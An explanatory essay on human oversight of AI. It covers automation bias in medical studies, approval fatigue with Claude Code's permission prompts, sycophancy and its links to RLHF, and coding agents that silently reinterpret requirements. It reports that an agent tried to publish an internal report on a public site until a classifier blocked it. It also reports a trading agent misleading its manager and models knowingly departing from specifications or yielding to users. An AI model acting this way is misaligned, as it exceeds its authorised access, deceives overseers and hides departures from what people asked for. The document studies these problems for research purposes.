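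*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes the study in detail. Four Polish centers introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

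The fall might have another cause, because the patients in the two periods differed. But the later group had more men, who have adenomas more often, so the rate should have risen, which makes the fall more convincing. The study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also didn't decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison.

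A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, this final rate was not significantly different from the initial one.

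Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the examinations without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Both they and Zhou mention an experiment in which people's eyes moved less far across the screen when the AI was on. If the Polish doctors kept that habit in examinations without AI, they were searching less widely but could still recognize an adenoma, which is closer to complacency than to lost skill. However, neither study measured where the doctors looked. The Norwegian doctors also typically did only about a hundred or a few hundred examinations with AI, and years of use could have a different effect.

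### Reviewing the work of agents

AI agents also increase the volume and speed of the work people have to check. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency where AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate. If the agency used to approve 20 harmful applications in 1,000, it now approves 30 in 3,000. Its reviewers have no more hours in the day than before, so each check takes time from another, and even a reviewer who wants to check everything can't.

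*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that an agent's users have to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time. To supervise it well, they would have to follow its reasoning, plan, tool choices and past actions, but it produces all of this faster than anyone can read. So they take shortcuts. Some experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code which passes its tests is correct.

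Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the damage builds up and "oversight degrades the overseer," because people who let agents do the thinking get less practice at the critical thinking that supervision requires. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as it works. The difference is real, but much of their evidence for lasting harm comes from self-reports and studies of other activities, such as a brain-recording study of people writing essays with AI. The evidence that people review agents' actions poorly is stronger.

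Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, just as most of the drug alerts that doctors override are false, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. A plan covers a whole piece of work in one decision, so reading it is worth more than reading one command among hundreds.

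To find out whether people were reading permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

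The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so L was close to zero for them. People may be more careful with their own files. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the faster, less careful ones from the start. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions. Still, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and six in seven testers approved them.

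The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers refused six. A person reviewing requests after the classifier would therefore have caught only about 5% of its misses. The test covered only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the classifier blocks safe ones.

People who approve fewer actions may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work alone more often but also interrupted it more often. According to notes on the study by jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. An agent can take many actions in one turn, though, so a higher rate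 of interruptions per turn does not necessarily mean a higher rate per action.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies in which people looking through long logs of an agent's actions missed small errors that had large effects.

Poor review could also make later agents harder to review. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on users' reactions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired people approve whatever sounds fluent, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They describe this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

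Since nobody can approve every action, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Some users already do something similar. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four agents at once and checks on them when necessary, but reviews their work more closely when it affects other teams.

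This saves attention for the cases where L is large, if people can tell in advance which cases those are. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude was uploading a report to an internal drive, a task few people would think worth watching. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the classifier stopped it.

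## How seeing the machine's answer first weakens review

A reviewer can read every case carefully and still miss the machine's errors, because people look at a case differently once they have seen an answer. For example, an editor who translates a sentence before reading the machine's version may notice that a word has two meanings. If the editor reads the machine's version first, they only have to decide whether it sounds right. It usually does, so they may not notice the second meaning.

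A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first looks for reasons to keep or change it instead of working out the case themselves. The answer also suggests where to look, so they may search the rest of the case less thoroughly. If they were unsure, they may adopt both the machine's answer and its apparent confidence.

### A starting point, a narrower search and borrowed confidence

A machine's partial answers can also mislead people. Shi and colleagues asked people to name a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer. An AI model broke the question into smaller ones and answered some of them. Three people worked from these answers, each starting with a different name the model had supplied, and each chose a different wrong director. The model's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the method didn't show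 it to them. One of the three people who worked without help found him, after nearly ten minutes.

Eye-tracking provides evidence that people search less when they can see the machine's answer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 study in which ten readers of screening mammograms judged 60 cases unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases. The median reader recognized 71% of these cases unaided but 39% with the tool. With the tool, readers also fixed their gaze on these cases slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56).

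What readers decided changed far more than how they looked. Unless their looking at the tumor itself dropped much more than the averages suggest, most of the harm probably came from how they judged what they saw.

The same readers did better on healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, correctly passing 39% of them instead of 21%. In one of these cases, six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did so with the tool, although it had marked three regions. The tool's suspicion scores for those regions were only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. But the readers may simply have become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would also explain why they missed more cancers and passed more healthy cases. So the absence of marks may not explain the whole drop in cancer detection.

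The best evidence that people borrow confidence from AI comes from questions hardly anyone can answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer any of them. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%.

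In a later experiment, people also reported how confident they were. Access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. When people earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI a little less (on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4) and got 17% right. They still declined to answer only 2% of the questions, although declining cost nothing. In the last experiment, people saw the advice without asking for it, and again almost stopped declining.

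Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI got wrong so that participants couldn't get right answers by following it, but participants didn't know this. Someone who believes an AI usually knows such things has a reason to feel more confident after reading its answer. Participants' confidence may have been reasonable, but it came from the AI, so a manager could learn little from it about whether the answer was right.

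People also follow machines without feeling sure. In one question from Shi and colleagues, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. Three people working alone judged, correctly by the dataset's label, that the message was not deceptive, with confidence ratings of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three others first saw an AI model's arguments for both answers. All three said the message was deceptive, with ratings of 50%, 25% and 50%.

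### 35,613 judgements with and without help

These examples come from an October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, which reported 35,613 judgements by 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Others tested factual or cultural knowledge, or asked which of two AI replies a user had preferred.

Three people answered each question without help. Three others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument for it. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from simply following the model. A third group of three worked through subtasks set by Gemini 3 Flash, which had usually filled in the answers already. The most common answer in each group counted as the human answer.

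| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate answers from Claude** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Claude got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions Claude got right | 76% | 84% |
| **Subtasks from Gemini** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Questions Gemini got right | 78% | 89% |

Overall accuracy changed by no more than two points. People who got help were right more often when the model was right, but their catch rate, measured here as accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, fell by about two-fifths with both kinds of help.

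Claude alone was right on 65.3% of the questions, and people working without it were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong. A perfect referee, who always picked the right answer when either had it, would therefore have scored 78.0%. When people saw Claude's candidate answers, they were right where Claude was wrong on only about 7% of the questions, so a perfect referee would have scored about 72%.

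Actual rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's did far worse. Shi and colleagues tried various rules, mostly based on confidence, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even the best rule for each combination scored, on average, 0.3 points below the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

AI assistance also made people's errors more like the model's. Judging by the accuracy figures in the table, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.41 to about 0.62 with Claude's help and 0.68 with Gemini's, while Claude's and Gemini's errors correlated with each other at 0.60. An assisted person was therefore no better a check on the model than a second AI that makes similar errors.

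The loss appeared on safety questions too. When a detailed plan for a household robot was unsafe, people recognized this 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers, and 84.9% with subtasks. With help, people were better at approving safe plans.

Offering several candidates rarely protected people from Claude's errors, even though the right answer was often on the list. When Claude's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies, which is worse than choosing at random among three. They couldn't see which answer was Claude's top one, so its arguments for that answer were presumably more persuasive.

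Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people judging the robot plans without help, compared with 43 who did so with subtasks.

The other limitation is that the researchers scored people against the answer each model gave when it worked alone, which could differ from the advice on a person's screen. On the factual and cultural questions, for example, the model working alone could search the web, but the assistant could not. Some people may therefore have seen correct advice on a question that was counted as a model error. This probably makes the effect look smaller than it was, and it means 20.6% is not the rate at which people resisted bad advice.

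Results varied widely by task, so a team can't assume its own task will follow the average. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness, but the candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on questions that required looking up facts.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

Earlier experiments in medicine found larger effects, partly because researchers chose the errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious one looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

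| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggested grade was right. More experienced radiologists did better when it was wrong, but even the most experienced gave the wrong grade more than half the time. Suggested grades that were too high also skewed inexperienced radiologists' grades more than those of the other groups.

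The gaps of 37 to 60 points overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include any benefit from right ones. The study can't separate the two because no one graded the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have graded 65% correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 45.

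The radiologists also had good reason to trust the system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which would happen only about 3% of the time with a system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was in the main test. A sensible person would therefore have expected fewer errors than it went on to make. Sánchez adds that real systems err far less often and that nothing in the experiment could harm a patient, so the figures don't measure how often radiologists follow wrong advice in practice.

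*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to judge a language model's answers. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which were unaltered for half of the physicians. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

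Blinded graders scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% on average with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, their average scores on the other three differed by about 23 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the altered cases. A woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case the physicians had received.

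As Sánchez points out, every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that some harm remained after training but not whether training reduced it. The comparison group also had correct advice on all six cases, so part of the difference may come from the other group lacking good advice on three of them.

A 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians with their own unaided performance. According to Bihorac, 457 clinicians in 13 US states judged cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI.

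### What explanations add

Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used, but this did little to recover the 11.3 points. They were testing whether an explanation helps people recognize a bad answer, since a bad answer often has bad reasons.

A highlight shows which part of the image influenced the model's answer, but the clinician still has to interpret that area. A clinician who has just read "pneumonia" and sees a highlight over a cloudy patch of lung may take the patch as confirmation, even though fluid from heart failure can look similar.

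Explanations may add little to good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own and 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, a further gain small enough to be due to chance.

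Sánchez cautions that many explanations come from a separate calculation after the prediction, which only approximates how the model reached it. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Such an explanation can make an answer more convincing without helping the reader tell whether it is right. The results of Benk and Miller's word puzzles fit this concern, since people who saw a recommendation with an explanation accepted a theme on less evidence than people who saw the recommendation alone.

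Time spent reading a machine's explanation can also look like careful review. In the study by Shi and colleagues, one question asked which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people working alone chose correctly in 27 to 80 seconds. Three others answered through subtasks that Gemini had written and filled in, such as which reply offered more empathy. They took 57 to 347 seconds, mostly spent on Gemini's reasons for its choice, and all three instead chose the reply that Gemini favored.

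Some explanations do help. In a pilot study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), radiologists looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays. A box around the suspicious region improved their performance whether the AI was right or wrong. The box gives radiologists a specific place to examine, and they can often see for themselves that nothing is there. Sánchez suggests something similar about AI in general, that a flagged region is easy to check, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly.

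Shi and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which people checking facts relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its conclusion.

The chest X-ray study also found that wrong AI results misled radiologists less when they believed the results would be deleted than when they believed they would stay in the patient's file. Overruling the machine may feel riskier when there will be a record of it, because the doctor might have to defend the decision later. If so, some people follow wrong advice to protect themselves, and a better explanation of the advice won't change that.

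### Wrong advice from other people

Zwaan and colleagues have objected that wrong information from any source would do the same harm. A physician who hears a wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague may also stop looking for the right one.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this with physicians reading X-rays. People wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system and some as from a human expert. Wrong advice reduced accuracy to a similar extent under both labels.

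The radiologists in that experiment also rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as AI advice, according to the follow-up study *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Their lower opinion of the advice didn't protect them from its errors, so telling reviewers to be more skeptical of AI may change their attitude more than their decisions.

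The label sometimes matters. In the follow-up, where all of the advice was correct, physicians who were not radiology specialists were more accurate when they believed it came from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls the wider question unsettled. Some studies it cites found that people rely more on machines than on other people, and others found that they forgive a machine's errors less easily.

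The objection seems largely right about how wrong advice misleads its reader, but machines and colleagues can still pose different risks to an organization. A doctor might ask a colleague about one difficult case in twenty, and the next doctor might ask someone else. An AI system can give an answer on every case in the hospital, so any mistake it keeps making reaches every doctor who uses it.

The objection also affects what researchers should call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial with 72 physicians, defines it as accepting automated output uncritically, which can happen even when no information contradicts the output.

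By the stricter definition, a study has to show that people had evidence against the machine's answer and would otherwise have used it. The studies by Jabbour and by Shi include people working without advice, so they come closer to this than those by Dratsch and by Qazi. The physicians who read about the woman with drooping eyelids had contradictory evidence in her symptoms and blood test, but the AI had also given them false evidence for ALS, from a test that never took place. Physicians who believed that this test was real were partly reasoning correctly from a false fact, as they might from a mislabelled laboratory report.

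Accepting a wrong answer isn't always a mistake in judgment. A clerk who is less accurate than an AI and can't tell which of its answers are wrong does best to accept them all, even though this catches none of its errors. The clerk shows bias only if they had a way to recognize an error and didn't use it.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people were right on more than a third of the questions each model got wrong, so they had some way of recognizing errors. People who saw Claude's candidate answers lost much of that ability and were no more accurate overall. With Gemini's subtasks, people gained two points in overall accuracy, so a team that cared only about accuracy might accept the loss.

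### People who answer first

Most people don't follow advice blindly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, found that wrong advice often lowered performance, but that people agreed with it less often than with right advice. Experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice.

People who have already given an answer tend to keep it. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose first answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI disagreed. In a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer even more often, in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%).

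But the dermatologists were just as reluctant to change their answers when they were wrong. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and the dermatologist switched in only 139 of them, or 10%. They kept the wrong answer in the other 1,245, and gave up a right answer after bad advice in 82 cases. Dermatologists in this group ignored good advice about 15 times as often as they followed bad advice, and the AI barely improved their accuracy.

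Something similar may explain the results of a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that some physicians dismissed correct advice that conflicted with their first impression, or that they wrote poor prompts, but the trial didn't measure either.

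Clinicians asked to accept or reject a recommendation may behave quite differently from the dermatologists. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the right ones. The paper contrasts these results with the dermatologists' but notes that the dermatologists were specialists classifying images, while its own participants judged short descriptions of primary care cases. The difference therefore can't be attributed to who answered first.

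Still, both patterns make sense if people give too much weight to the answer they start from, whether it is the machine's or their own, and so tend to keep its mistakes. Judging first therefore protects a team only to the extent that the person's first answers are good. A specialist who would have caught a third of the machine's errors has good reason to judge first, but a novice who is usually wrong when the machine is right may do better to see its answer first.

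## When the machine accepts a person's mistake

A person's beliefs are usually part of the question, so a language model reads them before answering, much as a reviewer reads the machine's answer before checking it. Suppose a user asks for a letter claiming a boiler repair under a ten-year warranty and says the boiler dates from 2017, but the attached invoice shows 2014. If the model writes the letter as asked, the team misses an error that the model could have caught from the invoice.

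Deference occurs when a model accepts a person's claim or instruction despite evidence that it is wrong. It is one form of sycophancy, which also includes flattery and excessive praise.

The model can fail in three ways. It may never compare the two dates. It may notice that they differ and write the letter anyway. Or it may point out the invoice, get the reply "No, it was 2017", apologize and write the letter. All three produce the same letter but need different remedies. A model that doesn't compare the dates needs to check more, one that stays silent needs to report what it finds, and one that backs down needs to distinguish a bare denial from new information.

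### Telling the three failures apart

A tester can start with a neutral question, such as what year the invoice gives. If the model gets that wrong, it could not have caught the user's mistake. If it gets it right, the tester puts the user's claim back in and sees whether the model objects. If the model objects, the tester has the user insist without giving a reason.

| Failure | Neutral question | Request containing the mistake | After the user insists |
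|---|---|---|---|
| Can't recognize the mistake | Wrong | Accepts it | Not needed |
| Overlooks it, or notices and stays silent | Right | Accepts it | Not needed |
| Gives way | Right | Corrects it | Accepts it |

A model's written reasoning can sometimes show whether the model overlooked a mistake or detected it and didn't report it. The answers alone can't show this, because a model can contain a fact and not use it. If the reasoning mentions the invoice but the letter doesn't, the model detected the mistake and didn't report it. If neither mentions the invoice, the model probably overlooked the mistake, though written reasoning can leave things out.

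A made-up detail can stop a model from reporting that information is missing. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four small open models arithmetic problems that lacked a necessary fact. One question asked how much money a seller made, but the problem gave no price. When the question included the detail that the seller was born in Ohio, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information, but when the added detail was a price of $3 per item, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Usable details like this price reduced the share of replies that reported a gap by 8 to 30 percentage points across the four models.

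The first reply shows that the model could detect the missing price, but it doesn't show that the model detected the gap the second time and failed to report it. Using the $3 was also reasonable, since a user may be adding a fact. Accepting a figure this way is riskier when it comes from a search result or another program. Small models also often accept plainly false premises, as Apple's on-device model did with questions about things that don't exist.

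### What Bayes' rule says about trusting the user

Too much trust in the user can cancel out good evidence. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | user wrong) / P(evidence | user right)

Suppose an invoice dated 2014 is 30 times more likely to turn up if the user has the year wrong than if they have it right. If users get such dates wrong 5% of the time, the odds that this user is wrong are 1 to 19 before the model reads the invoice and 30 to 19 afterwards, a probability of about 61%. If the model assumes users are wrong only 0.1% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 999 and end at 30 to 999, a probability of about 3%. To get from 0.1% to 61%, the model would need evidence almost 1,600 times more likely if the user is wrong than if they are right.

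Whether the model should speak up depends on how much more harm a mistaken claim does than a needless question. If it does ten times as much, the model should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The model that starts at 5% should therefore ask about the invoice, while the one that starts at 0.1% will write the letter, even though both gave the invoice the same weight.

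The same rule applies when the user insists. Say a model is 90% sure of its answer, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. An objection is three times as likely when the answer is wrong, so the model's confidence should fall to 75%, and it should keep the answer. Repeating the objection without a new reason adds almost no evidence. But a model that counted each repetition as new evidence would fall to 50% after the second objection and 25% after the third, and would drop its answer.

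*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) includes one such conversation, about the belief that swimming right after eating causes dangerous stomach cramps. The model corrected the belief and held its position through three rounds of pushback, but then endorsed the belief. It may not have been doing this calculation, though. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses Bayes' rule only as a standard for judging whether a change of answer was justified, because earlier research found that models often depart from it.

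### Does training on approval teach agreement?

Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the chat model towards answers that score well. If people prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher.

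*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this preference in the data. Five leading assistants, all trained on human feedback, behaved sycophantically on four kinds of writing task, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. In human comparisons collected by Anthropic, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But the reward model also favored truthful answers, other things being equal, so agreement and truth were competing.

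In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an account in which OpenAI attributed this behavior to giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked.

Their paper also works out when training on approval makes a model more agreeable. In an idealized version of RLHF, training changes the chance of each answer like this:

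new chance ∝ old chance × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors answers with higher rewards. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and endorsements score one point higher. Training then raises the share of endorsements to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. If corrections score one point higher instead, endorsements fall to 8% with β = 1. If the model never endorses the claim before training, the share of endorsements stays at zero.

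Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake or to answers that correct it. For each of many questions in which the user was mistaken, they collected 64 answers of each kind. The models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

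Two papers from November 2026 suggest that human preferences are only part of the cause. One of them, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined three sets of comparisons, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps were often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. In one test, users described their views and then asked the model to choose between two positions. Before any preference training, the models sided with the user about 72% of the time after learning only to predict text, and 80% to 92% after training on example conversations. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons,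 by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

These results fit the mathematics, in which training on approval strengthens a habit the model already has. A developer who cleaned up only the preference data would leave much of that habit in place. The largest commercial models may differ, but outsiders can't check because the developers don't publish copies from each stage of training.

### Wrong corrections from users

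Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested whether models agree with users in order to please them. They gave four 2026 models exam questions along with a user's wrong suggestion. The instructions said either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. If the models were agreeing to please the user, the suggestion should have shifted their answers less when only the grader would see them, but the shift was about the same in both versions. On factual questions, these models seem to give the user's suggestion too much weight as evidence, rather than reach a different answer and hide it.

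The models also gave other sources too much weight. In another test, the model received a wrong suggestion on the half of the questions it had first answered correctly, and the right answer on the half it had first answered wrongly.

| Who backed the suggested answer | Claude Opus 5 adopted it | Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A credible source, such as an expert or textbook | 27% | 98% |

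Half of the suggestions were right, so Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56% of the wrong ones when they came from the user. Opus 5 looks like the better check on a user's mistakes, but it must have rejected at least 46% of the right suggestions even when they came from a credible source. Telling models to resist the user also made them less responsive to experts and textbooks, which the instructions hadn't mentioned.

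A model that changes its answer after a user objects may be correcting itself rather than yielding to the user. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) separated these cases in about 760,000 replayed conversations with eleven models. They ran each conversation with and without the objection and compared the results to measure its effect.

On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when the user objected. It showed its working in 15% of replies when there was no objection, and in 70% to 91% after four of the six polite objections. Most of the recalculated answers were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated a contrary opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. If a test counted only changed answers, both models would appear to be giving in to the user.

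Which model gives way most also depends on how the user objects. On 240 short moral dilemmas, a user's contrary opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often, compared with 13 for Haiku 4.5. Mild doubt raised the rate by only 5 points for GPT-5 mini but by 22 for Haiku 4.5. A manager who tests the models with only one kind of objection could easily choose the wrong model for the team.

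On average, models gave way about 40 points more on dilemmas where their own answers had varied from one attempt to the next. That is partly sensible, since someone who is unsure should be easier to persuade. But Sonnet 5 also changed its verdict 17.5 points more often on dilemmas it had judged the same way all 21 times before. Nine of the eleven models ran without visible reasoning, and they might give way less with it.

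Training a model to resist pressure can make it ignore evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to keep right answers when a user merely disagreed. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking task, but it corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often when given evidence. Training models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it.

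### Requirements that agents reinterpret

A coding agent can also find what looks like a problem in its instructions and settle it without telling anyone. In November 2026, *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang) studied a form of this called specification satisficing, in which the agent considers an approach that meets a requirement but then chooses one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The person doesn't find out about any flaw in the requirement, and if there was none, the agent has introduced an error.

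One task asked for a function that repairs the failed parts of a data record while preserving the correct parts. The agent considered applying new data only to the failed parts, but decided to merge it with the whole original record, which could overwrite correct parts. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". It had noticed the conflict with the requirement and could have asked about it. The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

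Wang and Zhang's remedy, SatisFix, interrupts the agent just before it writes code. The agent first receives a message, supposedly from the people who wrote the task, asking where it has decided to handle a requirement differently, as if they might revise the task. It then receives a second message explaining that the first wasn't from them and that the task hasn't changed. For each choice, the agent must now list alternatives and plan how to check it. The agent then runs the checks and finishes the task.

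Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna reported such choices in 61 of 113 long programming tasks, and agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash reported them in 105. The agents gave four kinds of reason.

| Reason for departing from the requirement | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| It can be read another way | 36 | 77 |
| Some cases it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
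| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |

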